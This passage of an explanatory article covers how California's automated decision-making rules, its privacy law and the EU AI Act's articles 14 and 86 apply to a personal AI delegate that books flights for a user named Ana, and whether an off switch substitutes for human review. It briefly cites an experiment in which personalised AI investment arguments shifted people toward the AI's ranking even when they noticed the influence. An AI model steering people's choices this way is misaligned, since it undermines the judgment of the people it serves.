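California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. They must give notice, explain the logic on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny things such as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care, so the rules don't cover Ana's flight. California's general privacy law helps her more, because it counts inferences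 about a person's preferences as personal information and lets people ask larger businesses to correct inaccurate information.

### The law that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without checking it. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

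Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. Article 86 covers decisions based on most of the systems in Annex III, a list of uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. Booking flights and buying groceries aren't on it. The list includes systems that insurers use to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not a delegate that helps a customer choose a policy. A delegate that picks the wrong health cover could seriously harm Ana and still fall outside the list, which is based on what a system is for, not how much its user relies on it.

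Even the duties on systems listed in Annex III have been delayed. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, and Digital Policy Alert records that the Council adopted the amending law on 29 June 2026. A supplier could follow article 14 voluntarily, but the awareness of automation bias it calls for may not achieve much. In the experiment with personalised investment arguments, people noticed that the AI had influenced them and still moved toward its ranking.

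### Is an off switch enough?

Lawmakers could extend the right to contest automated decisions to those made by any personal delegate. The case against doing so is that Ana chose her delegate, can instruct it, and can switch it off and book her own flights. Loan applicants need a right to challenge the bank's credit score because they can't switch it off. Human review would also raise the price of Ana's service, and it might mean letting a stranger read her travel history and messages over a $25 mistake.

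This argument is weaker than it looks, because a delegate that saves Ana an hour on each trip is worth keeping despite one wrong line about her, and the supplier knows that. Changing suppliers may not help either. The GDPR gives people the right to take the data they provided to another company. Regulators read this as including records of their activity, but it doesn't cover what a company has inferred. The line about cheap fares therefore wouldn't be transferred, but a new delegate could infer it again from the same bookings.

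An off switch also doesn't help a user who doesn't know about a mistake or can't manage without the delegate. Someone with failing eyesight who relies on a delegate to order food and medicine isn't as free as Ana to stop using it.

Whether a right to human review is worthwhile probably depends on the purchase. For flights and groceries, a human reviewer adds little. Ana would gain more from a right to see which line determined a booking and to have her correction applied to later ones, whether or not the booking counts as an automated decision. A right to have a competent person review the decision would be worthwhile when choosing an insurance policy or a course of study, because those choices are hard to reverse and depend partly on facts that somebody else can check.
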